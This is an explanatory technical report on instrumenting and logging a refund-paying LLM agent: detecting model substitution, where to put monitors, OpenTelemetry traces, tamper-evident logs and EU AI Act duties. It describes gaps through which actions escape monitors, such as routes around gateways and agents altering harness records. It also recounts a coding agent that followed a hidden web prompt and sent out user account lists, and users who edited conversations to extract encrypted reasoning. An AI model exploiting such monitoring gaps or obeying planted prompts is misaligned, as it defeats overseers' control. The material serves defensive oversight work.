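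Researchers have tried to detect this from the text an API returns. In the set-up of *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the auditor sends prompts to the API and compares the responses with those of a reference copy of the advertised model that it runs itself. If the provider sends a share q of requests to a substitute, the responses come from a mixture:

observed responses = (1 − q) × advertised model + q × substitute

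When q is small, most responses are genuine, so the difference is hard to detect. The test prompts must also look like ordinary traffic, or the provider could recognise them and send them to the right model.

Detecting a substituted model is harder because honest hosts don't all run the same model in the same way. Differences in serving software or in temperature, which controls how random the output is, also change the text. *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this by looking for responses that are unlikely for the claimed model at any temperature. A substitute writes some of these responses, while changes in temperature shift the output in ways the claimed model can account for.

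Its evaluation used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 honest endpoints that served two open-weight models through OpenRouter, a routing service. The false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on every honest endpoint. When a substitute answered 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Other tests that allowed for the same range of honest set-ups had no power to detect this level of substitution, which is about 20 responses in 200 requests.

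This is real progress, but deployers would still need to check each alarm. Suppose a deployer tests 1,000 endpoints, of which 50 substitute a tenth of their responses. At a 69% detection rate and a 6.9% false alarm rate, the test would flag about 35 of those 50 and 66 of the other 950, so nearly two in three alarms would be false. A single clean result is also weak evidence, because the test could miss almost a third of such substitutions even in the settings where it works well.

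A statistical test can show that a set of responses probably didn't all come from the advertised model. It can't identify the model behind any one response, such as the decision to pay the customer 480 euros. It also needs a reference copy of the model, which a deployer can't have for Claude, GPT or Gemini. For those models, the deployer can compare this month's responses with last month's and detect a change, but the change might be a new version, a different setting or a substitute. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* finds that log probabilities, the model's own figures for how likely each token was, give stronger guarantees where an API returns them. Proof of which model decided a single payment would have to come from the provider's side, for instance from hardware that attests which model it ran. Until then, the shop's rule about large refunds can check only which model the shop requested.

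### The refund agent's search, compaction and remote agent

The status of each event below depends on whether the monitor can read the event's content, not just detect the event. The shop runs its own harness in every row.

| Event | What the shop can log | What it can't read | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Web search, with OpenAI's tool | Each action and usually the queries; all page addresses, on request | Some queries; possibly the text of the pages | Partly visible |
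| 5. Task sent to the courier's agent | The full message | Nothing | Visible |
| 6. Parcel lookup by the courier's agent | Nothing, unless the courier volunteers a record | The lookup and its result | Hidden |
| 7. Reply from the courier's agent | The message, task state and any artifact | How the agent arrived at its answer | Visible |
| 8. Compaction, with OpenAI or xAI | That it took place, and with OpenAI any messages left in plain text | What the encrypted item carries forward | Hidden |
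| 8. Compaction, with Anthropic | The summary | Why Claude left something out | Visible |

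## Choosing where to attach the instruments

The shop can log its payments, its memory writes and its messages to the courier's agent only if it attaches an instrument at a point these events pass through. The four options are the agent framework, the connection between harness and model, the boundary where tools run, and the operating system. They differ in whether the shop can stop an action as well as record it, and in how easily a misbehaving agent can tamper with the instrument.

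### Callbacks inside the agent framework

Many deployers build their harness on a framework, a ready-made library such as LangChain or CrewAI that runs the agent loop. A callback is code from the deployer that the framework runs at set moments, much like Anthropic's hooks. Just before a tool runs, the callback receives the tool's name, its arguments and the session it belongs to, so the shop can log a request to refund 480 euros on a particular order without interpreting anything.

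MI9 collects its events at this level, using an adapter for each framework to translate the framework's events into MI9's schema. Wang and colleagues write that frameworks with callbacks, such as LangChain and CrewAI, support "comprehensive behavioral monitoring", while wrappers around an API mainly expose actions. Their table of adapters shows narrower coverage: tool calls, chain execution and "limited cognitive events" for LangChain; delegated tasks and interactions between roles for CrewAI; and workflow transitions and decision points for LangGraph, a related framework that arranges an agent's steps as a graph. No entry for an existing framework includes changes of goal, which MI9's permission review depends on. Only the entry for custom frameworks covers everything relevant, and there the deployer has to write the code that reports each event.

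The table is the better guide, since a callback runs on the deployer's side and can't receive reasoning that the API never returned.

Callbacks also miss anything that bypasses the framework. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) describes AgenticRV, a system that connects monitors to LangGraph and other agent software. AgenticRV receives events about model calls only from components that support callbacks. The paper's demonstration called its model through a plain web client, so it produced no such events. A team that did the same would have a log of tool calls but no model calls, and no error message.

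Frameworks usually offer a way to pause for a person's approval, but the pause may not stop every pending action. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six frameworks, five of which can pause before an action. In all five, the pause held up its own branch of the run but not other actions requested in the same step. If the refund agent requested a payment and an email together, the customer could read that her money was on its way while a manager was still deciding whether to approve the payment. In LangGraph, resuming after a pause also repeated whatever the step had done before it, so a step that paid and then waited for someone to approve the email would pay twice. With live models, actions went ahead despite the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the problem did not occur.

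### A gateway between harness and model

The shop could instead have its harness call a gateway, a server that forwards each request to the provider and returns the response. The gateway can record the whole conversation, including the model's tool requests, any reasoning summaries, the token counts and the encrypted blocks, whatever framework the harness uses. This is probably the least work for a company with twenty agents built on different frameworks.

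The gateway records what the model asked for, which may differ from what happened. If the harness runs a 480-euro payment request twice, the gateway's log still contains only one request. The result reaches the gateway only with the next model call, after the money has gone. A note that the harness saves to memory on its own never passes through the gateway.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) puts gateways that handle only model traffic in the same class as harnesses with no controls. That seems slightly harsh, since a gateway could withhold a response that contains a forbidden tool request, leaving the harness nothing to run. But the gateway still can't stop anything the harness does on its own.

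### The boundary where tools run

An instrument between the harness and its tools can record each call with its arguments and result, and can also block a call. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tool servers. These servers are programs that offer operations such as an order lookup. A gateway can relay MCP calls for many agents at once.

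*Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) places a gateway here only to record activity, and argues that instruments inside the agent's own software are weak when someone may have misconfigured or altered that software. Its design also requires the basic record (time, tool, operation and outcome) to survive if later processing fails, which is sensible for any logging system.

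A tool gateway's main weakness is that it covers only the tools connected through it. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and identify which ones each kind of control can check. A gateway for tool servers that the harness reaches over HTTP checks one path. Many MCP servers run as local programs that exchange text with the harness through a pipe instead of over the network. Routing these through the gateway too raises its coverage to three paths. Permission checks inside the harness cover five, because they also apply to the harness's own functions and to programs it starts.

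Toyoda and colleagues ran only four of the 15 paths and derived the rest from the designs. In one run, they combined the harness's permission checks with a gateway and replayed 15 scripted actions. Eight actions, including file writes and direct network connections, took effect without any check. *Kairos* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that a monitor placed where tools are dispatched receives only the actions an agent declares.

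Default framework settings are not a safe starting point for a payment tool. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the default paths in LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe leave the deployer to decide whether a requested call is authorised. In a test with a simulated payment system, an unguarded framework carried out an unauthorised payout, but a check at the tool boundary refused the identical call.

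### The operating system

An agent has to go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to start a program, open a file or connect to a network, whatever framework it uses. eBPF, a Linux feature, runs small programs inside the kernel whenever a chosen event occurs. The kernel first verifies that these programs will terminate and use memory safely. An administrator can use eBPF to record an agent's activity without changing the agent.

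*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to connect what a model writes with what the computer then does. It attaches to the sending and receiving functions of the encryption library that the harness uses for its web traffic, where it can copy each prompt just before encryption and each response just after decryption. It collects a second stream of records from the kernel, covering programs started, files opened and connections made.

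AgentSight then uses three clues to match the streams. It tracks which process started which, so it can trace a command back to the agent through several intermediate programs. It looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response. It also looks for details that appear in both the response and the action, such as a file name. Suppose a response contains a command to delete a folder called "orders", and 200 milliseconds later a process descended from the agent deletes that folder. All three clues link the deletion to that response. A second language model then assesses whether the matched record looks suspicious.

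In one of three case studies, a coding agent was building a software project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured the whole sequence and merged 521 events into 37, and the second model gave the sequence a high attack score. In another case, AgentSight found an agent repeating the same failed web search. In the third, it recorded six coding agents delaying each other with locked files. The cases show that the method can work, but Zheng and colleagues report no false alarm rate.

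AgentSight slowed three coding tasks, each run three times, by 3.4%, 4.9% and 0.4%, an average of 2.9%. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) later measured AgentSight's slowdown on similar tasks with a newer version of the same coding agent. They found 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%.

They also describe a case AgentSight misses. An attacker gets an agent to write a script and schedule it to run every hour. When the system's scheduler starts the script, the new process doesn't descend from the agent, and the time window has closed. AgentLoupe labels the script file when the agent writes it, and any process that opens the file inherits the label. This tracking added 4.5% to 8.0% to the running time. Bao and colleagues tested AgentLoupe on two cases and haven't measured how often the labels spread too far or not far enough.

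AgentSight reads traffic before it is encrypted for the connection, but it can't read the model's hidden reasoning, because the provider encrypts that block of the message with its own key. Monitoring from the shop's kernel also can't capture the searches on the provider's servers or the parcel lookup on the courier's, because they run on other machines.

Ordinary kernel records give little information about what an action means. They might show that the refund agent's process connected to the payment company, but not that it paid 480 euros on a particular order. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that connecting records from such outer boundaries to the agent's own steps takes extra work.

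In theory, a kernel control can check 13 of the 15 paths in *guardscope*. ActPlane, the kernel control Toyoda and colleagues ran, checked seven of the 15 scripted actions and missed all seven tool calls and one network message. The harness's permission checks covered only those seven tool calls. Together, the two controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, which is a good argument for combining a kernel control with one that checks tool calls. ActPlane also failed to load on two other Linux kernel versions, so a deployer should test a kernel instrument after every system update.

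| Attachment point | Could the agent alter the record? | Added delay | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework callbacks | Yes, if it can run code in the harness's process | About 0.3 ms for the first monitor on a tool call (Ferrando) | Usually silently: an action outside the framework leaves no record |
| Gateway to the model | Not if the gateway runs on a separate machine the agent can't log in to | One extra network hop per model call, plus any checks | An outage stops the agent; a harness that calls the provider directly leaves a silent gap |
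| Tool boundary | Not if the gateway runs on a separate machine; yes for a wrapper inside the harness | About 1 ms per write for an external gate (Khan) | An outage stops the tools; a tool with another route leaves a silent gap |
| Operating system | Not without control of the kernel | 2.9% longer runs on average (AgentSight) | Often silently: model text is missing if the harness uses an unexpected encryption library |

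Ferrando's figure leaves out the time a real monitor needs to reach a verdict, because the monitors in the timing tests answered immediately. The entry for the operating system holds only if the agent has not gained kernel privileges, an assumption *Agent-Warden* (2026) states for its own kernel monitor. A deployer who runs the harness with administrator rights can't rely on that assumption.

### Observing an operation or holding it

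An instrument can report an operation while it goes ahead, or hold it until the monitor gives a verdict. AgentSight reports requests to the kernel, while *AgentBouncer* (2026) holds each one before the kernel carries it out, so a refused operation never takes effect.

A deployer can hold events at some points but only observe them at others. In AgenticRV, it can hold a LangGraph tool call, an MCP request or an outgoing message to another company's agent, but it can only observe the status updates and documents that the other agent sends back. An event's name doesn't show whether the event could be held. For example, an MCP record marked "before" may come from an instrument that only observed the request.

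A monitor may also fail to answer because it has crashed or takes too long. The deployer has to decide in advance whether the instrument then lets the held operation proceed (fail-open) or blocks it (fail-closed). The refund agent's payments should fail closed, because a wrong payment may be impossible to recover, while a blocked one delays a customer by perhaps an hour. A recall search could reasonably fail open.

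Ferrando sets out the conditions a deployer must meet to claim that holding prevents unsafe actions. Every action must pass through the holding point, the monitor must reject every unsafe one, and a rejection or a failure must block the action. The checks must also happen one at a time. Otherwise, if two refund requests for the same coffee machine arrive together, both checks may find that no refund has been paid yet, and both payments go out.

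A test with scripted actions shows that the monitor may need records from more than one point. The agent was allowed to send an outside report on an incident only after someone had approved that incident. Approvals took place in LangGraph and reports went through MCP. With records from both points, each with its incident number, the monitor blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both legitimate ones. Without the incident numbers, an approval for one incident let through a report on another. With records from MCP alone, the monitor had no record of any approval and blocked both legitimate reports. The test is small, but the shop could easily repeat either mistake by watching the payment tool without sending the monitor the courier's reply, or by sending the reply without the order number.

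The log should distinguish attempted actions from completed ones. Suppose the refund agent requests a payment before the parcel is back and the gateway refuses. The log should record the attempt, but not a payment. A monitor that treats the attempt as a permanent violation will keep refusing the refund after the parcel arrives. As *Kairos* points out, the agent also needs to be told about the refusal. Otherwise it may carry on as if the payment had gone through and email the customer.

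### Whether a separate monitor must diverge

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) argues that no separate monitor can be relied on, because it will inevitably diverge from the system it watches. An agent's capabilities depend on its code and the services it can reach, while the monitor's coverage depends on rules that other people wrote, often at another time. McCann gives the example of an agent with tools for email, database queries and web browsing, and a filter on outgoing email. The agent could look up confidential data, put it into a web address and open that address with the browsing tool, which would send the data outside the company without passing through the filter.

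He adds a calculation. If a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can act, and each action is independent, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes it is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000.

For an agent with a fixed set of tools, the independence assumption makes the result look worse than it is. The refund agent doesn't pick its paths at random. Its monitor misses the courier's parcel lookup in every run but, if the shop has set it up properly, catches every payment. An action the monitor misses may also be harmless. The calculation suits a coding agent that can run any command better, since nobody can list in advance everything it might do.

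McCann's remedy is to build agents whose code can only describe actions. A single component checks each description, performs the action and records it. The record can't diverge from the action because the same step produces both. McCann, who works at the company Mashin, says this requires a new architecture and that deployers can't add it to an existing system as an extra layer.

For a single tool, though, a deployer can get most of the benefit without rebuilding anything. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that is the only holder of passwords and keys. The agent refers to a key by a placeholder, and the gateway inserts the real one only after authorising the call, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to use. The *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) places the check at the target systems, which reject any credential except the broker's. If the shop moves its payment key to such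 a gateway and cancels every other key, the agent can't pay without creating a record.

So divergence is avoidable where a tool can act only through the recording point, but it returns as soon as there is another route. *CONTINUITY* (2026) describes a similar broker and deliberately includes a direct path around it, which lets an action take effect while every check on the normal path works correctly. A forgotten payment key in an old configuration file would create the same kind of path around the shop's gateway. The connection may also fail after the payment company has accepted a payment, leaving the gateway with a record of the request but not its outcome.

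McCann limits his argument to actions that affect the world. Neither his remedy nor a tool gateway would give the shop a record of the model's raw reasoning.

### Gateways that edit earlier messages

Some gateways change the conversation as well as recording it, for instance to mask personal data or remove instructions planted in a web page. These changes can conflict with how providers protect encrypted reasoning. According to Anthropic's developer guide *preserved thinking*, when a reasoning block is sent back, the API checks whether the system prompt, the tools and the messages before that block are still the same, and by default rejects the request if they aren't.

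Suppose the customer's first message contains her bank account number. The gateway lets the number through on the first two model calls, but an updated filter masks it before the third. The reasoning blocks from the first two calls belong to the unmasked message, so the API returns an error, and retrying the same request doesn't help. The refund stops even though the courier has just confirmed the return.

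Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, an article for customers, says the rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers accounts created since 31 August 2026. Anthropic explains that people trying to copy its models have edited the conversation before a reasoning block to make Claude decrypt the block and print it. A gateway that masks an account number has a different purpose, but the API can't distinguish its edits from theirs.

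A gateway can accidentally cause the same error if it takes each message apart for logging and leaves out fields that look empty when rebuilding it, including the empty text field of a reasoning block. Anthropic suggests capturing two consecutive requests and checking that the part they share is byte-for-byte identical, a test that suits gateways well.

The deployer can ask the API to drop the affected reasoning instead of rejecting the request. The run then continues, but the model loses that block and all later reasoning, and the deployer has to repeat the setting on every later call in the session. The response lists the dropped blocks if the deployer has turned that listing on, and the monitor should log the list. Anthropic warns that dropping blocks can greatly increase the number of output tokens.

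It is better to avoid late edits. The gateway can mask the account number before the first call and mask it the same way in every later call, since the API compares only the versions it receives. The gateway can add a message at the end to give the model a new instruction partway through. It can also add a removal notice to withdraw a tool, leaving the original list unchanged. A planted instruction is harder to deal with once the model has read it, so there is reason to check tool results before they enter the conversation.

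### Where to instrument the refund agent

The shop should put its main instrument at the tool boundary, in a gateway on a separate machine. The order lookup, the payment, the email, the memory write and the messages to and from the courier's agent would all pass through it. The gateway should hold the only payment key and the only password for the email account. It can then check the amount, the order number and the courier's reply together just before it sends the payment.

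Payments and emails should wait for a verdict and fail closed. Order lookups don't need a verdict, but the gateway should withhold the customer's data if it can't write the record. Otherwise, a rule that restricts emails after a confidential read could fail unnoticed.

The shop should also replace the provider's web search with its own search tool behind the same gateway. The gateway could then record every query and block any that contained the customer's address. The shop would have to pay for a search service and maintain the tool, and the search results may be worse.

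Callbacks in the harness are enough for the remaining records: the reasoning summaries from the four model calls, the compaction, the requested model and the token counts. The monitor doesn't need to hold any of these events. A separate gateway to the model would add little for a shop with only one agent, and it might alter the conversation and trigger Anthropic's error. Callbacks are easier to tamper with, so no rule that protects money should depend on them alone.

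At the operating system level, the shop should block unneeded connections instead of tracing everything. The harness's machine only needs to reach the provider and the tool gateway. The refund agent can't run commands, so AgentSight would mostly record the harness making the same few connections. If the shop later lets the agent run scripts, for example to read damaged invoices, it should add kernel monitoring first.

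## Recording the run in a shared format

Callbacks in the harness record the refund agent's model calls, the tool gateway records the payment, and a third system holds any manager approval. To check the payment against the courier's reply, a monitor needs a way to match both records to the same case and find the order number in each. OpenTelemetry, an open standard, has conventions for generative AI that solve much of this problem.

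### Spans and their attributes

A trace is the linked record of a whole run, and a span is one timed operation within it. Each span has attributes, which are named values such as the name of the model or tool.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specifies that the span for a model call is named after the operation, usually `chat`, followed by the model name. The recommended attributes include token counts and the reason the model stopped. The span also has two attributes for model names, `gen_ai.request.model` for the model the deployer requested and `gen_ai.response.model` for the one that generated the response. The second is useful for the shop's rule about large refunds, but the instrument can only copy the name the provider returns, so it can't detect whether the provider has covertly substituted another model.

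Each tool execution gets a span named `execute_tool` followed by the tool's name. The span's `gen_ai.tool.call.id` attribute holds the identifier from the model's request. If the harness runs the same payment request twice, the trace contains two `execute_tool` spans with the same identifier, and the monitor can raise an alarm.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds an `invoke_agent` span that records the agent's identifier, name and version. The span's kind is `CLIENT` if the agent runs as a remote service and `INTERNAL` if it runs in the same process as its caller. The shop's own run therefore appears as an `INTERNAL` `invoke_agent` span, and its request to the courier's agent appears as a `CLIENT` one.

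### How identifiers link records across services

Every span holds the trace's identifier, its own identifier and that of its parent, the span that started it. When the harness calls the tool gateway, it sends the trace identifier and the current span's identifier with the request. The gateway then records its own span under the same trace, with the harness's span as its parent. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, defines the format for passing these identifiers between services.

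Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools*, a guide from a database company, explains that an agent and the MCP server it called used to produce two unconnected traces. Version 1.39 of the conventions added rules for MCP, and the server's span now appears under the agent's, provided both sides pass the identifiers on. According to Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026), OpenTelemetry's eBPF instrument can now add the identifiers to logs that an older service already writes, so the shop may not have to rewrite its order system.

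The shop can also send the identifiers to the courier, but the courier keeps its spans in its own storage. The two companies could match their records quickly after a dispute, but the shop still gets no copy of the courier's record of the parcel lookup. A matching identifier also doesn't prove who sent a request, because any caller can put any identifier in the header.

If the customer writes again the next day, the harness will probably start a new trace. The attribute `gen_ai.conversation.id` links the two traces. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, instrumentation should fill it in when the ID is readily available, so a deployer that manages its own conversation history may have to add it.

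### The refund agent's trace

An abridged trace of the refund, with invented values, might look like this. In this example, the shop uses the set-up recommended earlier, with its own search tool and a tool gateway reached over MCP, and it records the payment's arguments and result.

```
trace identifier 7c1e...d2 on every span

invoke_agent refund-agent  (INTERNAL)  10:00:00.0 to 10:00:48.6
|    gen_ai.agent.version = 14
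|    gen_ai.conversation.id = case-7731
|
|-- chat example-model  (CLIENT)
|      gen_ai.request.model = example-model
|      gen_ai.response.model = example-model-2026-09
|      gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 395
|      gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens = 310
|      gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["tool_calls"]
|-- execute_tool order_lookup  (INTERNAL)
|
|-- chat example-model  (CLIENT)
|-- execute_tool web_search  (INTERNAL)
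|-- invoke_agent courier-agent  (CLIENT)  10:00:15.2 to 10:00:21.8
|
|-- chat example-model  (CLIENT)
|      shop.compaction = true
|-- execute_tool pay_refund  (INTERNAL)  10:00:33.0 to 10:00:33.9
|   |  gen_ai.tool.call.id = call_04
|   |  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments =
|   |      {"order": "C-2209", "amount": 480, "currency": "EUR"}
|   |  gen_ai.tool.call.result = {"status": "accepted"}
|   |-- tools/call pay_refund  (SERVER, recorded by the gateway)
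|-- execute_tool send_email  (INTERNAL)
|-- execute_tool save_note  (INTERNAL)
|
|-- chat example-model  (CLIENT)
       gen_ai.response.finish_reasons = ["stop"]
```

Twelve of the thirteen events appear here in some form, and the courier's parcel lookup is missing. The task sent to the courier and the reply share one span. The four reasoning events appear only as token counts inside the `chat` spans.

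The attribute `shop.compaction` isn't part of the standard. OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, *Gen AI*, has operation names for model calls, agents, workflows, tools and document retrieval, but not for compaction, a manager's approval or a change of goal. A deployer that wants to record MI9's `goal.set` event in this format has to define it.

OpenTelemetry's software normally exports a span when the operation ends, so the payment's span reaches the monitor only after the money has left. The check that holds the payment therefore has to run in the gateway, on the live request. The trace is useful for raising alarms afterwards and for investigating them. If the harness crashes during an operation, the trace may have no span for it.

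### Fields for reasoning

OpenTelemetry records the number of reasoning tokens in `gen_ai.usage.reasoning.output_tokens`, a field that Greptime dates to version 1.41. The total in `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` should also include these tokens, which removes one difference between providers. In the earlier example, Google reported 297 thought tokens and 171 output tokens, so an instrument that follows the convention should record 468 output tokens, of which 297 are reasoning. A deployer should test this on a real response, because an instrument that just copies Google's two numbers will record the total as 171.

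Reasoning text goes in `gen_ai.output.messages`, which stores each message as a list of typed parts, such as text or a tool request. It has no separate attribute, but the format includes a `reasoning` type for these parts. A reasoning part holds what the API returned, which is a summary at best. If summaries are switched off, the part is empty or absent, whichever format is used to record the run.

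Greptime's guide is more optimistic. It describes an agent's reasoning as a black box in ordinary traces and says the agent spans "crack that open". In its example, the guide's author added the note "Model decides to search" next to a `chat` span. The span itself records that a model call took place and that a search followed, but not why the model chose to search. The format does provide a standard place for the reasoning token count, so the monitor can detect missing summaries in the same way for every provider.

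### A standard still in development

OpenTelemetry has not declared these conventions stable. Datadog reported that in June 2026, version 1.42.0 moved them from the main collection to a separate repository so that the group responsible for them could work at its own pace. The old definitions remain in the main collection only as deprecated stubs. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post from the software company TrueFoundry, reported that the new repository was still marked "Development" on 21 August and had no official release. Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention a release, and neither do the ten latest posts on OpenTelemetry's blog (2026) as of 16 November. This is weak evidence that there has not been one, but a first release would normally get an announcement.

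Greptime thinks the core concepts have settled and calls building on them "a reasonable bet". That seems right for a deployer's logs, since the alternative is a private format that no other tool can read. It is riskier for a monitor, because attribute names may still change, and a rule that uses the wrong name never fires and gives no error.

Version 1.37 already renamed `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name` and reorganised how instruments record messages. Instruments written before then should keep sending the old format by default until someone sets `OTEL_SEMCONV_STABILITY_OPT_IN` to `gen_ai_latest_experimental`. If the shop's rule for flagging calls to unapproved providers reads `gen_ai.provider.name`, it will miss those calls when they come from a library that still sends `gen_ai.system`.

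OpenInference, OpenLLMetry and various framework formats are rivals that describe the same operations with incompatible attribute names. The programme of Open Source Summit Europe (2026) lists a talk on these formats. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, Groves (2026) gives silent failures as one reason to take the conventions seriously.

The shop should translate all records into one version of the conventions at a single point, before the monitor reads them. The natural place is the OpenTelemetry Collector, a program that receives records and forwards them to storage. In May 2026 it gained a component that normalises generative AI records. The shop should also store the version of the conventions with each record and reject any record missing a field that a rule depends on.

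### What the default settings leave out

Instrumentation that follows the conventions records metadata by default, such as model names, token counts and durations, but no message content. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that prompts and tool arguments can contain sensitive data. The project also cites storage costs, privacy regulation and the need to grant access to operational data and users' data separately.

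These are good reasons for a team that wants to know why its agent is slow, but the default removes almost everything a monitor's rules need. The payment's span would record that `pay_refund` ran for 0.9 seconds without an error, but it would omit the 480-euro amount, the order number and the account that received the money. The span for the courier's agent would show that the courier replied, but not whether it said the parcel had arrived.

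Only one of the eight failures in the earlier table, gradual change of behaviour, has a rule that runs mainly on metadata, because that rule counts tool calls. Most of the others need at least one value from inside a call, such as a recipient, a payment method or a sensitivity label. So a deployer could install a standard instrument and see a complete tree of spans on its dashboard, but have a monitor that can check hardly any of its rules.

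The deployer has to turn on content recording, often in more than one place. Messages, system instructions, tool arguments, tool results and tool definitions are all separate opt-in attributes. According to Greptime, many instruments record message content only when the variable `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT` is enabled. Microsoft's VS Code Copilot has its own setting. Even with recording on, an instrument may truncate long messages, and the storage system may impose a size limit.

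Sampling is another default that makes sense for performance work but not for monitoring. Companies often keep only a fraction of their traces to save money. If the shop kept one trace in ten, chosen at random, about 90% of the improper refunds would never reach the monitor. The shop should exempt the agent's traces from sampling.

OpenTelemetry describes two ways to record content. The deployer can put it directly on the spans, which suits testing or storage that already meets privacy rules. Or the deployer can store it separately and put only a reference on the span, which OpenTelemetry recommends for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data. Instrumentation can support this with a hook that receives the content and uploads it. The hook should run even for traces that sampling drops. OpenTelemetry hasn't yet defined a standard way to write the reference, so each deployer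 has to choose an attribute name, which other companies' tools won't recognize.

### Making the record usable as evidence

A log good enough for finding bugs may not settle a dispute. Suppose the customer says she never received her 480 euros, or an auditor asks whether the agent paid before the parcel arrived. The shop needs to show when each event happened, who was responsible for it, and that nobody has changed the record since.

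Each machine timestamps its records with its own clock. Under the rule that requires a manager's approval within 60 seconds, an approval given 41 seconds after the request is in time. But if the approval system's clock runs 25 seconds fast, the recorded gap is 66 seconds and the monitor reports a violation. The shop should synchronise its clocks and also store the time at which a central system received each record, so that an investigator can compare times from a single clock. The links between spans also help establish the order of events, because a parent span starts before its child even if their timestamps suggest otherwise.

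The conventions include fields for the agent and the conversation, but none for the person the agent acts for. The shop has to add the customer's account and, for approvals, the manager's. A developer can easily forget to do this in one of twenty places. Datadog reports that version 1.58.0 of OpenTelemetry's main specification introduced a remedy, context-scoped attributes. A program sets such an attribute once for a part of its work, and every record it produces in that part inherits the value. The feature is optional, and OpenTelemetry's software for each programming language still has to adopt it.

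The agent's version number is only useful if it changes whenever the agent's behaviour could change. The shop should raise it for every new system prompt, tool list or model setting, because otherwise "version 14" may refer to two different agents. It should also keep the old configurations.

The shop can prevent changes by using append-only storage, which accepts new records but blocks edits and deletions of old ones until a set date. The harness and the gateway should hold credentials that only let them add records. An agent that gains control of the harness can then add false records but can't remove true ones.

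Hash chaining makes changes detectable even if someone gets around the storage controls. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short digest, and the slightest change to the data produces a different digest. For each new record r, the log computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

where hₙ₋₁ is the digest stored with the previous record and ‖ means that the two are joined together. Say record 7 is the courier's reply that nobody has scanned the parcel, and record 10 is the payment. If an employee later changes record 7 to "parcel received", its digest no longer matches the stored one. He can replace that digest too, but then record 8's no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

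An employee with full control of the log can recompute the whole chain, though. The shop therefore has to put the latest digest somewhere he can't reach, for example by sending it to its auditor every hour. The auditor checks the log by recomputing the chain and comparing the result with the digest it received. This reveals any change to records that existed when the last digest was sent, but someone could still rewrite up to an hour of later records undetected.

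Chaining protects a record only after the log has accepted it, so it can't detect a false amount written by the harness or an event that an instrument never reported. Because each span arrives when its operation ends, the log should chain spans in order of arrival and keep each span's start time in its record.

### Privacy against completeness

The shop wants a log complete enough to check every refund, but its customers' messages contain bank details, addresses and sometimes health information. European data protection law requires the shop to keep personal data no longer than it needs and, in many cases, to delete a customer's data on request. The shop couldn't comply if it stored everything in an append-only log, because it couldn't delete the entries.

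It would be a mistake to solve this by recording no content. A better choice is to split each record in two:

| Part of the record | What it contains | Who can read it | How long the shop keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event record, in the chained log | Times, tool names, order number, amount, approval, a code for the payment account, sensitivity labels, token counts, a digest of the full content | The monitor and the team that runs it | As long as the accounts for the order |
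| Full content, in a separate store | Messages, tool results, reasoning summaries, encrypted reasoning blocks | Named investigators, with every access logged | Six months, or until a dispute ends |

The monitor can check the payment rules from the event record alone. To check that a refund goes to the original account, it only needs to test whether two account numbers match. The gateway can therefore replace each number with a code computed from the number and a secret key, so equal numbers get equal codes. A hash without a key would be too weak, because someone could hash every plausible account number and look for a match.

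The shop can delete a customer's messages without breaking the chain, because the chain covers the digest of the full content, and the digest stays. Before computing the digest, the shop should add a random value to the content and store the two together. Once both are deleted, nobody can test guesses such as "the customer is ill" against the digest.

After the text is deleted at six months, an investigator could still establish that the agent paid before the courier confirmed the return, but not what the customer had written to persuade it. A shorter retention period would be risky because a note in the agent's memory can affect a run weeks later. For an agent that handles medical or legal matters, a deployer might reasonably choose a shorter or longer period.

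The shop should redact only the logged copy. Masking the live conversation partway through a run could trigger the errors Anthropic's API returns for edited messages. The shop can't redact encrypted reasoning blocks, so it should keep them in the store with the strictest access and the earliest deletion.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Three articles of the EU AI Act deal with logs in high-risk systems. These systems include AI used for certain purposes, such as hiring or assessing creditworthiness, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that pays refunds for coffee machines almost certainly isn't one. If the shop used an agent to decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably be assessing creditworthiness, and the articles would apply.

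The Act also uses "provider" differently, to mean whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The shop would be both the provider and the deployer of the instalment agent, even though the model belongs to another company.

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or has changed substantially, monitoring the system after its release, and enabling deployers to monitor its operation. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according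 to its instructions for use.

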